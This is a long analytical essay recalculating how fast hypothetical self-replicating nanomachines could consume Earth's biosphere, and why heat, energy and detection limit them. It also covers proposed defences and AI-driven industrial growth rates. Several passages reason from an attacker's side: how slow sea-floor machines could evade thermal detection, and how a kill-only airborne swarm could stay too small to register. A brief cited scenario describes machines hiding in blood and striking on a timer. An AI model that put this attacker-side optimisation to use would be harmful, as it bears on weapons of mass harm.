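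Freitas estimates that all living things contain 1.1 × 10¹⁵ kg of carbon. At 100 MJ/kg, turning all of it into machines would release 1.1 × 10²³ joules. With the spare capacity at 285 K, the whole heat-limited stage takes a little over four months, and the last doubling takes about two months. At 300 K the whole stage takes 25 days, compared with Freitas's estimate of seven months.

In the same paper, Freitas estimates that burning the entire biosphere would release about 10²³ joules, which supports the correction. The 5 × 10²³ joules in his last cycle is five times that amount, so machines that lived on biomass could not have produced it.

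*The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) is a later, more careful census of every major group of organisms. It combined hundreds of studies and found about 550 billion tonnes of carbon, half of Freitas's figure. The uncertainty is a factor of 1.7 either way. Plants hold about 450 billion tonnes of the carbon, mostly in stems and trunks. About 15 per cent of the total is in microbes deep underground, where replicators on the surface would not easily reach them. Halving the carbon halves the times again, so the heat-limited stage at 285 K takes about two months and its last doubling takes about one month.

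### The energy in living matter

Freitas's estimate of the biosphere's energy is too high by a larger factor than his estimate of its carbon. Schramski, Gattie and Brown (2015), in *Human domination of the biosphere*, estimate that living matter stores 35 MJ per kilogram of carbon, or 1.9 × 10²² J in total, which is about a fifth of Freitas's figure. His larger carbon estimate accounts for a factor of two of the difference. The remaining factor of about 2.5 arises because he applied the energy content of dry wood to living matter that is largely water.

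Some of this energy becomes waste heat, and some stays in the replicators' product, because diamond is itself a fuel. Freitas puts the energy needed to make a kilogram of diamond from carbon dioxide at about 33 MJ. If living matter holds 35 MJ per kilogram of carbon and diamond holds 33, machines that turned all of the carbon into more diamond-like machines would have only 2 MJ/kg left for waste heat. Freitas recognized the general problem and wrote that chemical energy alone might not be enough to complete the conversion.

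At 100 MJ/kg, making each kilogram of new machines takes 133 MJ in all. The machines could turn about a quarter of the biosphere's carbon into more machines, but would have to burn the rest for energy. They would not run out of oxygen, since Freitas calculates that burning a mass of sugar equal to the whole biomass he assumes would use up only 0.5 per cent of the atmosphere's supply. The attack would still kill the forests, but it would release only 1.4 × 10²² joules. By Freitas's formula, the Earth could shed that heat at 285 K in about two and a half weeks.

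The machines would need another source of energy to convert the remaining carbon. Recoverable fossil fuels hold up to 4 × 10²² joules, according to Schramski and colleagues, but burning them would add to the heat. Using sunlight would add much less heat, because the ground would have absorbed most of that sunlight anyway, but sunlight arrives slowly. Freitas estimates that a square metre of land receives at most about 10⁷ joules of visible sunlight in an eight-hour day, a tenth of the energy he estimates is in the living matter on it.

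### A better model of the Earth

The denominator also needs checking, because Freitas's model of Earth leaves out the clouds and ice that reflect sunlight and the greenhouse gases that trap heat. These omissions partly cancel, so his starting temperature of 281 K is only seven degrees below the real average of 288 K.

Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, put both effects back. They wanted to know how long a civilisation could go on using more energy before its waste heat made its planet uninhabitable, and the answer was less than a thousand years at a growth rate of one per cent a year. The same equation works for replicators:

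ΔT / T₀ = (1 + 4Q / ((1 − A) · S))^¼ − 1

ΔT is the warming, T₀ is the temperature before it (288 K), Q is the waste heat per square metre, S is the sunlight reaching the top of the atmosphere (1,360 watts per square metre), and A is the share of that sunlight the planet reflects (0.3). To test the equation, Balbi and Lingam used it to predict the warming from future waste heat in the United States and western Europe. They got 0.36°C, while detailed climate simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54°C, so the equation somewhat underestimates warming.

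By this estimate, a rise of 4°C allows 13.5 watts of waste heat per square metre, or 6.9 × 10¹⁵ watts for the whole Earth. That is more than 300 times humanity's present energy use, but about 30 per cent less than Freitas's formula allows. Converting all the carbon in the census biomass would therefore take three months instead of two. The difference is larger at 300 K, because the real Earth needs to warm by only 12 degrees to reach that temperature, compared with 19 degrees in Freitas's calculation. This leaves room for less than half as much waste heat as his formula allows. Converting the census biomass at that temperature would take about a month.

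How much warming an attacker would accept depends on its aims as well as on physics. Balbi and Lingam cite modelling in which a rapid rise of about 6°C causes a global collapse of biodiversity, and an estimate that a rise of 12°C would make large parts of the Earth uninhabitable for humans and most other mammals. A state that wants to survive its own attack would have to keep warming well below that, or at least keep the hot period short. A group that does not care about surviving would be limited only by the temperatures that its machines and the biomass they consume can withstand.

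### Oceans, air and the ground underfoot

Both formulas describe a planet that has settled at its new temperature. Settling takes time because the sea and the air have to warm up first. Freitas calculates that the oceans and land together could absorb the energy of the entire biosphere with a temperature rise of about 0.01°C, if the energy were spread evenly through them.

Freitas set this aside because the machines would be sitting on leaves and wood, far from the deep ocean. If all the heat stayed in the machines and the biomass they were eating, it would in theory warm them by about 5,000°C. To escape, the heat would have to cross the film of still air that clings to any surface, and air conducts heat badly. Freitas assumes this film is one centimetre thick, so if the biosphere burned in 10,000 seconds, one side of the film would have to be 7,000°C hotter than the other. If it burned over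 six months, the difference would be about 4°C.

This argument is good against an attack that takes hours but much weaker against one that takes weeks, because hot air rises, damp leaves lose heat by evaporation and winds carry warm air out to sea. Freitas called his estimates here crude and left convection to others. By his figures, the atmosphere absorbs about 5 × 10²¹ joules for each degree it warms. Machines that run on biomass alone would release 1.4 × 10²² joules, which would warm the air by just under 3°C even if none of the heat escaped to space. If the top ten metres of the ocean shared the heat, the rise would be about 0.7°C. The planetary limit of 4°C would therefore hardly constrain such machines, provided that the heat can get away from the places where they make it. The carbon dioxide they released would cause further warming that would last long after the attack.

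The firmer limit is therefore local. Spread over the world's land, 1.4 × 10²² joules comes to about 10⁸ joules per square metre. By Balbi and Lingam's equation, ground kept just below the boiling point of water can shed about 430 watts per square metre more than it does today. At that rate, average land would need nearly three days to shed the heat, and a forest with five times the average biomass would need about two weeks. These times are rough, and convection would shorten them, but they are far longer than the two hours that copying speed alone would allow.

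### How wasteful would a weapon be?

All the times calculated so far assume a dissipation of 100 MJ/kg. Freitas took that number from Drexler's estimate for making carbon-rich products in systems where low dissipation was not a main design goal. Drexler also gave a theoretical figure of 0.1 MJ/kg for machinery that recovers almost all the energy it puts in because nearly every step is reversible. Freitas knew of no design that could do this. He expected early systems to waste energy, especially if they had to digest many kinds of living matter, and thought they were unlikely to do much better than enzymes, which evolution has been improving for billions of years. His benchmark for life was plant growth, at 38 MJ per kilogram of carbon.

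In *Freitas on Gray Goo*, a mailing-list post written within weeks of the paper, the programmer Hal Finney (2000) praised the calculations but objected to the use of Drexler's estimate, which is for designers who don't care about dissipation. Freitas's slow attacker is trying not to be noticed, so it would make low dissipation a main objective. Finney also found it odd to assume that advanced nanotechnology would be less efficient than grass. At 10 MJ/kg, the seven months shrink to about three weeks. He called the 20-month scenario "absurd" because the machines would go that slowly only if they hoped to finish eating the biosphere unnoticed, and people would notice the loss of New York regardless of the temperature.

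Finney's comparison with plants is uncertain. The 38 MJ figure is very close to the 35 MJ that Schramski and colleagues give for the energy stored in each kilogram of living carbon, so it may mostly measure the energy plants store rather than the energy they waste.

Bacteria are a better guide, and the data from them mostly support his estimate. Freitas and Merkle estimate that *E. coli* uses 48 MJ per kilogram when it grows on sugar, because it consumes three times its own weight in glucose. But that counts all the energy in the sugar, including what ends up in the new cell. Mehta and Kondev count only the energy that cells capture for their own use, and report about 10 MJ per kilogram for a wide variety of single-celled organisms. They can roughly reproduce this figure from basic physics. If a cell has to form one new chemical bond for every atom it contains, and each bond takes about 4.5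 electronvolts, the total is about 33 MJ/kg. In a rich broth, the cell has a tenth as many bonds to form, and the total falls to about 3 MJ/kg.

England (2012), in *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication*, derived a minimum for the heat that any replicator must release, which limits how far below that a machine could go. The laws governing molecules permit every process to run backwards, and from this he argues that the less likely a copy is to fall apart into its raw materials, the more heat its construction must give off. The minimum is therefore highest for copies that form quickly and last a long time. By his figures, *E. coli* growing in broth releases about 5 MJ of heat per kilogram of dry weight, less than three times the minimum he calculated for it.

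That minimum, about 2 MJ/kg, is twenty times Drexler's theoretical figure of 0.1 MJ/kg, and a weapon would also benefit from durable parts. But the minimum does not rule out Drexler's figure, because the two describe different kinds of machine. England used the rate at which protein bonds break spontaneously in water to estimate how likely a bacterium is to fall apart. Drexler's figure is for a hypothetical, nearly reversible machine that could undo its own work by running backwards.

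Freitas and Merkle later described their proposed assembler as having a "very low" energy efficiency. They assume that it wastes the energy of one bond for each bond it makes, or about 56 MJ/kg for pure carbon. The heat released also depends on the raw material. In his 1999 textbook *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, Freitas cites an example of Drexler's in which making diamond-like parts from hydrocarbons releases 17 MJ/kg, because the process burns the hydrogen in the feedstock. A machine would have to store that energy or release it as heat.

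Once the heat limit applies, the ability to replicate faster does not shorten the attack. In the seven-month scenario, the last doubling takes nearly four months, though a machine with a τ of 100 seconds could do it in 69 seconds. The machine could run a hundred thousand times more slowly without delaying the attack. Because slower machinery generally wastes less energy, a designer could use all of that slack to improve efficiency, as far as the chemistry allows.

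The best reply to Finney is that efficient designs may come long after wasteful ones, so the first weapons could well need close to 100 MJ/kg, and the world would have some years to prepare for better ones. Finney objected that Freitas had not presented his estimate as applying only to immature technology. He also thought the estimate did not fit Freitas's proposed defence, which includes machines able to inspect every plant and animal cell on Earth. Anyone who could build those could presumably build an attacker at least as efficient as a plant. Given what bacteria achieve, 10 MJ/kg is a reasonable guess for a well-designed weapon, though digesting wood and bone would take more energy than growing in broth. An estimate of 0.1 MJ/kg has much less support.

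### Attacks slow enough for the forest to grow back

An attacker could avoid the heat limit by going slowly, but then plants would replace some of what the machines ate. Freitas estimates that the machines must remove between 0.4 and 10 per cent of the biomass each year to stay ahead of regrowth. The lower figure comes from the extra carbon that forests and oceans were absorbing each year when he wrote, and the upper one from all the annual growth of the world's plants. The upper figure agrees with Schramski and colleagues' estimate that plants add about 2 × 10²¹ joules a year to a stock of 1.9 × 10²² joules.

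People have already shown that much of the biosphere can be removed slowly. According to the same source, humans have cut the carbon in living matter by about 45 per cent over the past 2,000 years, mostly by clearing land, and were still reducing it by about 0.3 per cent a year, after accounting for regrowth, when the estimate was made.

Regrowth could replace at most 2 or 3 per cent of the biomass during a three-month attack, and less as the plants disappeared, so it matters only for attacks that last years. Heat would not limit attacks that slow, because machines that turned 10 per cent of living carbon into copies of themselves each year, using 100 MJ/kg, would warm the Earth by only about 0.1°C.

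### How the answer changes with the assumptions

The table shows how long the whole heat-limited stage would last, calculated with Balbi and Lingam's equation on the assumption that all the carbon in living matter becomes machines. The calculation leaves out the heat that the sea and air would absorb, so a real attack could be faster if the heat did not build up locally.

| Dissipation | Freitas's biomass, 4°C warmer | Census biomass, 4°C warmer | Census biomass, 12°C warmer |
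|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MJ/kg | 6 months | 3 months | 1 month |
| 38 MJ/kg | 10 weeks | 5 weeks | 11 days |
| 10 MJ/kg | 18 days | 9 days | 3 days |
| 0.1 MJ/kg | 4 hours | 2 hours | 43 minutes |

The first three rows require more energy than living matter contains. If the machines had no other energy source, they would burn part of the carbon as fuel, and the times for the census biomass at 4°C would fall to about 24, 17 and 8 days. In the last row, heat hardly matters, and copying speed and travel would again limit how fast the machines could spread.

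## Could replicators grow first in the sea, the air or bare rock?

An attacker who starts with forests faces two problems: living matter holds too little energy to turn all its carbon into machines, and people notice when trees disappear. Both would matter less if the machines first multiplied on material that nobody harvests or watches, then moved on to living things once they were numerous. Freitas worked through three such cases (grey plankton in the sea, grey dust in the air and grey lichen on rock) and concluded that defenders could detect each of them early. His numbers support this fairly well for rock but less well for the sea floor, and they imply that defenders would have only a few hours for machines in the air.

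### Grey plankton

The sea holds far more carbon than living things do. Freitas counts 1 to 2 × 10¹⁶ kg in methane under the continental margins, much of it frozen into ice-like solids called clathrates, and another 3.8 × 10¹⁶ kg dissolved in seawater as carbon dioxide. Together they come to more than forty times his figure for the whole biosphere.

Energy is the harder problem. Methane and carbon dioxide can react to form solid carbon and water, but this releases only 0.5 MJ per kilogram of carbon. If replication dissipates 100 MJ/kg, a machine would have to process 200 kg of carbon this way to build one kilogram of itself. Burning the methane would release much more energy but requires oxygen, which Freitas suggests machines could ferry down from the surface in tiny pressurised tanks. They would need about seven kilograms of oxygen for each kilogram of new machines. To get that much from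 deep water, they would have to strip a thousand cubic metres or more. Growth would probably depend much more on how fast the oxygen arrived than on how fast the machines could copy themselves. Microbes that live on sea-floor methane without oxygen take weeks or months to double.

In return, the attacker would escape the heat limit that slows an attack on land, because the ocean could absorb the waste heat with hardly any rise in its average temperature.

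Freitas still expected instruments to detect the heat near the sea floor early. He considered a temperature difference of 1°C across the bottom 100 metres of water clearly unnatural. If the heat moves only by conduction, maintaining that difference takes 0.005 watts per square metre, or about 2 × 10¹² watts over the whole sea floor. A kilogram of machines with a replication time τ of 1,000 seconds gives off 100,000 watts, so 20,000 tonnes of them would produce enough heat, having used less than a billionth of the ocean's carbon.

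That threshold is too optimistic. Elsewhere in the paper, Freitas gives the Earth's natural heat flow as 0.05 watts per square metre, ten times the signal he hopes to detect. By his formula, the natural flow alone should produce a 10°C difference across the bottom 100 metres. No such difference exists, because moving water carries heat away much faster than still water conducts it. The machines would have to total 200,000 tonnes just to match the natural flow, and probably much more before thermometers could detect them.

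If the machines copy quickly, this error delays the defenders by less than an hour, the time the population takes to grow tenfold. Slow machines are a greater worry because a given mass gives off less heat as τ rises. With a τ of 30 days, 50 million tonnes of machines could stay below even the original threshold, and a single kilogram could grow to that mass in about two years.

Direct sampling of the sea floor might still find them. If 20,000 tonnes of one-micrometre machines were spread across it, each square metre would hold about 20 million. In the lowest millimetre of water, they would be about as common as natural cells of that size or larger, so even a small sample would contain many of them. But if they drifted upwards between making copies, natural cells could outnumber them by many orders of magnitude.

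The attacker would still have to bring the machines ashore, and Freitas does not explain how. A machine designed to digest methane in cold water at high pressure would need different tools to eat a forest.

### Grey dust

Air contains carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen, and sunlight passes through it. Freitas asked whether a machine made of only these four elements (CHON, from their chemical symbols) could float in the air and copy itself there. Its copying speed would depend on how fast it could collect carbon and light.

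Carbon dioxide is scarce in air, but its molecules move fast and strike a small object constantly. Freitas assumed that binding sites cover a tenth of the machine's surface and catch one molecule in every hundred that hit them. The replication time is the carbon needed for one copy divided by the carbon caught per second. For a machine one micrometre in radius, he reports 12,300 seconds. Putting his inputs into his equation gives 12.3 seconds, and the other entries in the table are also a thousand times too long. If the binding sites work as he assumes, the supply of carbon hardly limits how fast the machine replicates.

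That leaves sunlight. The time the machine needs to collect enough energy for a copy is

τ = 4ρER / (3 · f · e · I)

where ρ is the machine's density (2,000 kg per cubic metre), E the dissipation per kilogram, R the radius, f the share of the surface that collects light (a half), e the efficiency of the solar cells (10 per cent) and I the strength of the light. At 100 MJ/kg, a machine one micrometre in radius needs about four hours in bright sun, at 400 watts per square metre, and about fifteen hours in weak light, at 100.

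Smaller machines copy themselves faster because they have more surface area for their weight, but they are also more exposed to ultraviolet light, which breaks chemical bonds. Freitas's smallest replicator is only 59 nanometres in radius and needs a graphite shield 215 nanometres thick to survive long enough to copy itself. The shield increases the radius to about 275 nanometres and makes up 99 per cent of the total weight.

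Freitas gives this grain a τ of 2,750 seconds, or 46 minutes. That is a little fast if its solar cells are 10 per cent efficient, because it would then need about 3,700 seconds even in bright sun. But he assumes 30 per cent efficiency for the defenders' machines, and with cells like those the dust would need between 1,200 and 4,900 seconds, so 2,750 is a reasonable middle value.

The dust doubles every 32 minutes until the machines begin to shade one another. Freitas places this point where their combined cross-section equals the Earth's surface area. That takes about 370 million tonnes of machines, or about 500 million machines in every cubic metre of air. They would contain only as much carbon as fossil fuels release in eight days, at the 2025 rate reported in *Global Carbon Budget 2026*, an annual assessment of the carbon cycle. Once shading begins, a new machine mostly takes light from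 an older one. The population can then add only about 140,000 tonnes a second, however large it becomes, so growth turns from exponential to linear.

Covering the sky takes about 2 × 10²⁷ machines. The natural logarithm of that number is 63, so a single machine needs 63 replication times, or two days, to multiply to that many. The table compares this time with the 24 hours that the defence Freitas proposes, a net, would take to sweep the whole atmosphere.

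| Time since release | Event |
|---|---|
| 1.4 days | About 5 machines per cubic metre of air, near the limit of clean-room dust monitors |
| 1.85 days | The dust blocks 1 per cent of sunlight, enough for existing instruments to measure |
| 2.0 days | The machines cover the sky and growth turns linear |
| 2.9 days | A sweep that began at the 1 per cent mark ends |
| 74 days | The machines have used up the carbon in the air, by Freitas's estimate |

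The last step takes 72 days because the air holds over two thousand times as much carbon as the covering layer. Freitas based this time on 5.2 × 10¹⁴ kg of carbon in the atmosphere, a figure that is too low, apparently because he read a concentration by volume as one by weight. *Global Carbon Budget 2026* projects 427.7 parts per million of carbon dioxide for 2026, which contains about 9.1 × 10¹⁴ kg of carbon. The machines would take about 125 days to use that up.

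His statement that the dust blocks all sunlight after two days is also only roughly right, because machines floating at random would overlap and let through about a third of the light from an overhead sun. After three more hours of sunshine, less than one per cent would get through.

The two-day estimate also ignores travel time and darkness. To spread around the world in two days, the dust would need a few hundred release sites, and it could not copy itself at night. Gravity would not help the defenders, because a grain this small takes 16 years to fall ten kilometres through still air. Rain usually washes such particles out of the lower atmosphere within a week or two, which is far too slow to make much difference when the dust doubles every half hour.

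An attacker who only wants to kill people would not need enough airborne replicators to darken the sky. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* quotes a scenario from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the danger of human extinction from AI. In it, machines multiply "with solar power and atmospheric CHON", ride the jet stream around the world, hide in people's blood and strike on a timer. One gram of machines for every person on Earth would total about 8,000 tonnes. Spread through the air as dust, that mass would block about 0.002 per cent of sunlight, too little to reveal the attack through measurements of sunlight.

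### A net around the Earth

The net would be a square mesh of carbon fibres one nanometre thick, with openings of 460 nanometres, too small for the dust to pass. Freitas divides it among 4.4 × 10²² non-replicating defenders, each carrying a patch about a tenth of a millimetre across. Aircraft or rockets would release the defenders above the dust, and they would link up and sink through the atmosphere at ten centimetres a second, filtering the air.

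The proposal is attractive because the net weighs so little. Loads of 88 kg at a million sites, about 23 km apart, would total 88,000 tonnes, compared with 370 million tonnes of dust. Evenly spaced sites would mostly be at sea, although Freitas describes the arrangement as roughly one site per town.

Even a perfect net would be too late, because measuring sunlight would give only three and a half hours of warning before the machines cover the sky, and the sweep takes 24. Clean-room monitors might extend the warning to 14 hours, but only if they could pick out one machine among millions of ordinary dust grains. Freitas sized the defenders' solar cells for light of 400 watts per square metre, so the net would slow down under a low sun and stop at night, and a full sweep would take at least two days. His figures also imply that in 24 hours of sunshine, the dust still multiplying beneath the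 net could produce about 31 times the amount that covers the sky. The defenders could hold only about 28 times that amount, even with all their mesh folded into bags.

Freitas mentions a faster version, with 10,000 times as much mesh moving a hundredth as fast, which could filter the whole atmosphere in about 15 minutes. But by the measure he applies to the dust, a net that large would itself block the sun.

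Finney (2000), in a follow-up post titled *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, called the dust "an amazingly virulent threat" and was not convinced by the net, because defenders would also have to clean the lungs of every animal and probably every surface on Earth, and start again if they missed any machines. Freitas had seen part of this problem. He estimated that when the dust blocked 1 per cent of sunlight, there would be about 10,000 machines in each person's lungs and 10¹⁶ in the bodies of insects, and wrote that defenders would need quarantine procedures for birds and insects crossing the net. If the net cleaned the air perfectly but the machines in insects later escaped, they could cover the sky again after about 20 hours of sunshine.

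The best argument for the net is that the dust stops growing exponentially once it covers the sky, which Freitas thought would let the defenders catch up. By his estimates, they would arrive after the sky had darkened but months before the dust had used up the carbon. This would still help a great deal, because most plants can survive several dark days, while a dark season would ruin harvests everywhere. But the defenders would have to make repeated sweeps with larger nets than he describes, all built and in position before the attack.

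### Grey lichen

Lichens grow on bare stone and penetrate up to a centimetre into it. Freitas imagined machines that do the same, building themselves from silicon, aluminium, iron, titanium and oxygen. They would never run out of material, but rock contains very little energy. Most of the rock has already reacted with oxygen, and the iron that has not would yield only 0.75 MJ/kg, compared with 16 MJ/kg for sugar. Natural radioactivity supplies less than a millionth of a watt per cubic metre, at least a hundred billion times too little for machines of current design.

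These machines would therefore run on sunlight too. Freitas supposes that they cover all the world's land and turn 30 per cent of the light into useful energy for eight hours a day. That gives an average of 6 × 10¹⁵ watts, enough to build 60,000 tonnes of machines a second if each kilogram takes 100 MJ. At that rate, they would take 2.6 years to match his figure for the mass of all living things, and would by then have converted roughly the top centimetre of the land. The later census of biomass found half as much carbon, which would cut the time to about 15 months.

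Even the longer estimate may be too low, because plants already take most of the light that falls on forests and fields. If the machines could use the sunlight on only a third of the land, they would need nearly eight years to reach the same mass.

But an attacker has no particular reason to match the biomass. A layer one machine deep is enough to catch the light, and with the same inputs, evenly spread machines one micrometre in radius could cover bare ground in under five days. After that, they would shade one another. The attacker could stop there, with less than a ten-thousandth of the mass that the 2.6-year scenario requires, and send the machines against the neighbouring vegetation.

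A coating like that should be easy to find. Freitas thinks samplers could readily tell a mineral machine from a grain of rock or a soil microbe, and a film that absorbs sunlight would change the colour of a desert. The first sign would be a fine grey dust on the ground, well before plants became scarce.

### Which of these needs the most new chemistry?

Grey dust, the airborne kind of replicator, is the fastest of the three and depends on the least proven chemistry. In the designs Freitas examined, one part was 91 per cent carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen, but a pump and a gear were more than half silicon, which air contains only in traces of mineral dust. Finney added that many of Drexler's proposed methods for building such parts also use other elements. No known organism spends its whole life in the air, growing only on sunlight and gas.

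The pseudonymous blogger bhauth (2023), in *grey goo is unlikely*, argues that a machine which had to grip molecules such as carbon dioxide tightly at every step would use too much energy to compete with living things. This objection is weaker in the open air, where the dust would have no living competitors. The post also raises an objection to all diamond machines: nobody knows how to remove carbon atoms from diamond at low temperature, so it is unclear how a machine inside a diamond shell could open it to release a copy.

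In *A Proposal to Evaluate the Possibility of “Thermal Censorship”*, Freitas later raised the possibility that diamond replicators could not multiply outdoors at all. His simulations suggested that building with diamond is extremely reliable at about −190°C, but that at room temperature several steps can go wrong in ways the machine cannot undo. A desktop factory could refrigerate a small chamber and check its work, but a microscopic machine has no room to do either, so a few misplaced atoms could ruin every copy. The sea floor, at a few degrees above freezing, and even the coldest air are far too warm to prevent these errors. Freitas asked for $30,000 to study the question, which remains open.

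Grey lichen avoids the problems of diamond, but nobody has designed the machine. bhauth argues that in air or water it could not build with aluminium metal, because each new layer would oxidise, so it would probably have to use oxides and similar minerals. Some organisms already build with such minerals. Algae called diatoms make shells of silica and molluscs make theirs of calcium carbonate, but both use soft, wet cells to do it. The sea floor is the only one of the three places where microbes already live on the proposed food, and a slow, engineered relative of those microbes is more plausible than the machines proposed for the air or bare rock.

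### The view from another star

Stevens, Forgan and O'Malley James (2015), in *Observational Signatures of Self-Destructive Civilisations*, asked what astronomers would see if a civilisation on a distant planet had destroyed itself. For grey goo, they assumed that replicators had turned a quarter of a biosphere like Earth's into grains about a micrometre across. Some grains would hang in the air and make it opaque, much as in a nuclear winter, and the rest would pile up in dunes.

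A telescope might detect the dunes by their shadows. Loose grains lit from the side cast many small shadows, which vanish when the light comes from directly behind the observer. The Moon brightens by about 40 per cent for this reason as it approaches full, and Stevens and colleagues expect a similar brightening from a planet covered in "nano-sand" shortly before it passes behind its star. Dusty air alone would be weak evidence, because an asteroid impact can also cause it.

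The machines would remain long after the attack. Stevens and colleagues estimate that wind and rivers would carry no more than a few billion tonnes of the grains to the sea floor each year, and they conclude that the planet's surface might need several thousand years to recover. But a quarter of the biomass is about 1.2 trillion tonnes, so at one to three billion tonnes a year, a better estimate would be 400 to 1,200 years.

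## How fast could machines copy or consume an industrial base?

Grey plankton, dust and lichen all depend on chemistry that nobody has demonstrated. An attacker could instead build ever more ordinary mines, smelters, factories and power stations. These already exist, but they would have to run without people. If they multiplied fast enough, they would outproduce the enemy's industry. Replicators might also attack that industry directly by consuming its plastics, tyres and metals.

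### Factories that build factories

At present, an owner who doubles the number of machines needs roughly twice as many workers, who can't be manufactured. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) estimates how fast industry could grow if AI-controlled robots did all the physical work, including making more robots. A network of factories would together produce everything the network contains, like the industrial complex that Dyson imagined growing from his egg machine, so no single robot would have to copy itself.

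Davidson and Hadshar estimated how fast machines could initially copy an industrial base in two ways, both assuming present physical technology. The first uses figures for American manufacturers, who in 2022 produced about half as much value as their buildings and equipment were worth. If they had made only more buildings and equipment, they would have needed about two years to double the stock. Davidson and Hadshar think that very capable AI managers could make this two to four times faster.

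The other estimate starts with a humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of work a year. It pays for itself in five months, but the robots would also have to build new factories, which raises the doubling time to between one and two years. Free AI labour in design and management lowers it to about a year. This is a rough calculation based on money rather than physical quantities such as tonnes of steel. The note's main text gives a doubling time of about a year, but its appendix ends with "a few years".

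Growth would then speed up as robots became cheaper to make. Based on past cost trends in other industries, Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double one to five times before the growth rate itself doubles. When they extended these trends to the largest number of robots that sunlight could power, they got a final doubling time of a few days, a few hours or less than a second, depending on the trend. A doubling time of less than a second is absurd, so cost trends are a poor guide to the maximum growth rate.

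They therefore use animals to estimate the upper limit. They conclude that robots might eventually double in days or weeks, because fruit flies, which have brains, can double their numbers in days and rats can do it in about six weeks. But fruit flies eat food that other organisms have already made. Duckweed, which MacAskill and Moorhouse mention in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), is a better comparison because it lives on sunlight and dissolved minerals. It can double its mass in under 48 hours, though it does not have to make steel or computer chips.

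### What every industry needs from the others

Damon Binder used much better data, and Epoch AI cited his work as the one public example of the estimates it wanted. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) summarises the results for general readers. Binder assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost, exists, and asks how fast an economy could then grow with no other new technology.

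The data come from the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others. Companion tables record the buildings and equipment that each industry holds, and how fast they wear out. In *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), the series behind the summary, Binder looks for the fastest growth at which every industry still gets what it needs. If people consume nothing, the books balance when

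x = A·x + D·x + λ·K·x

Here x lists each industry's annual output. For each dollar of output, A gives the materials and services an industry uses up, D the equipment it must replace, and K the equipment it must own. The growth rate λ is 1/τ, so the economy doubles every 0.69/λ years. The highest possible λ is called the von Neumann growth rate, after the mathematician who also worked out how a machine could copy itself.

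Binder finds a maximum growth rate of 0.85 a year if plants run around the clock, apart from realistic maintenance stops, and labour is free. Paying for robots and computers lowers the rate to 0.79, more expensive mining and energy lower it further to 0.70, and construction and delivery delays bring it to 0.59, a doubling every 14 months. Robots are a small part of the total cost. If robots and computing cost ten times as much, the rate falls from 0.79 to 0.46, which is still a doubling every 18 months.

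An attacker could not start at this speed, because ordinary economies make too many consumer goods and too little machinery. In the fastest-growing economy, construction makes up 20 per cent of output instead of 5, and machinery 17 per cent instead of 1. Binder estimates that total production would take several years to double the first time. Electricity generation would take about four years to double, and another two to double again.

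Later growth could be faster than the 2017 methods allow, since companies chose those methods for a world of expensive workers and low interest rates. Robots do not need offices or driver's cabs, and building a machine to last 30 years wastes material if the economy will be many times larger in five. Binder's example of a better method is a 1947 steel mill, which employs fifty workers where a modern mill employs five but uses less machinery per tonne of steel. With changes like these, *The AI Industrial Explosion* puts the maximum growth rate at between 1 and 2 per year, or a doubling every four to eight months, using only technology that has already existed.

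### Energy sets the tightest limit

The energy payback time of a power system is the time it takes to produce the energy used to build it. If a solar panel takes 100 MJ to make and yields 10 MJ a day, its payback time is ten days. Even if energy were the only limit, panels that powered the production of more panels could not have a τ shorter than ten days, so their number could not double in less than about seven days.

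Energy is the tightest constraint in Binder's tables. With offices and similar costs removed and delays ignored, the economy's maximum growth rate is 1.15 a year, a doubling every seven months. That economy burns fossil fuels. If it ran on electricity from today's solar panels, the power industry alone would need 1.6 years to produce enough to replace itself, and the maximum growth rate would fall to 0.48 a year, a doubling every 17 months.

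Most of the material in a solar panel is there to make it last 25 years. Binder therefore designed a minimal one that lasts one year. It is a plastic film less than a tenth of a millimetre thick, which machines unroll over the ground and pin down with steel staples. The light-absorbing layers are perovskites, crystals that work well in laboratory cells but are not yet in large-scale use. A square metre of film weighs 100 grams, takes about 4 MJ to make and delivers an average of 40 watts at a sunny site, so it generates as much energy as it took to make in a little over a day.

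The wires and batteries cost more energy than the film. For a system that stores power overnight and sends it 1,000 km, the payback time is 10.4 days. The factories that make all this also take energy to build, and rapid growth makes that energy a heavier burden. If an economy doubles every two weeks, its average smelter is about three weeks old, and the energy that went into building it has to be spread over three weeks of output instead of decades. The payback time T therefore depends on the growth rate:

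T = T₀ + λ·S, where λ = 1/T

T₀ is the 10.4 days for the grid itself, and S, which measures the burden of the factories, is 154 days². Solving for λ gives 0.054 per day, or a doubling every 13 days. The table shows how the limit changes as Binder adds more burdens.

| What the calculation includes | Shortest doubling time |
|---|---|
| Panels, batteries and 1,000 km of power lines | 7 days |
| The same, plus the factories that make them | 13 days |
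| The same, plus time to build factories and process materials | 16 days |
| Factories with as much equipment as today's, without delays | 32 days |

Binder compared four designs, with and without storage and long power lines. Their doubling times stay between about ten days and a month, even if every transfer of material between steps takes up to twelve days. The least certain inputs are the factory masses. Binder had an AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, estimate the lightest plant that could perform each of 36 steps, and most of the ten most important plants came out lighter than their present-day equivalents. But the doubling time in the last row of the table does not depend on those estimates, and it is only about two and a half times the 13 days they gave.

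Smaller machines might copy themselves faster. An engineer commenting on the series calculated that most industrial processes run N times faster when everything is N times smaller, the same scaling that Drexler relies on. With machines a fifth of normal size, the engineer's self-copying workshop would double in about five weeks. But ovens and electric motors do not follow this rule, and the small machines would eventually have to build full-sized ones.

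Binder left atomically precise manufacturing out of the design but considered what it might change. Tiny machines that stored power overnight and sent it across a country would need about as much battery and conductor as any other machines, so they would still take weeks to double. If they did all their work where they collected their power, the thickness of the panels would set the limit, and he could not rule out a doubling time of several days. Freitas's grey dust would double much faster still, largely because it is so thin. A layer that covers the sky weighs less than a gram per square metre, compared with 100 grams for Binder's film.

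### Eight doublings to cover the land

The world uses about 20 terawatts (TW) of power. Binder calculates that his film, spread over all the world's land, would supply about 6,000 TW, or 300 times as much. Growing from 20 TW to 6,000 TW would require about eight doublings, which would take a little over four months at 16 days each, or about eight years at a year each.

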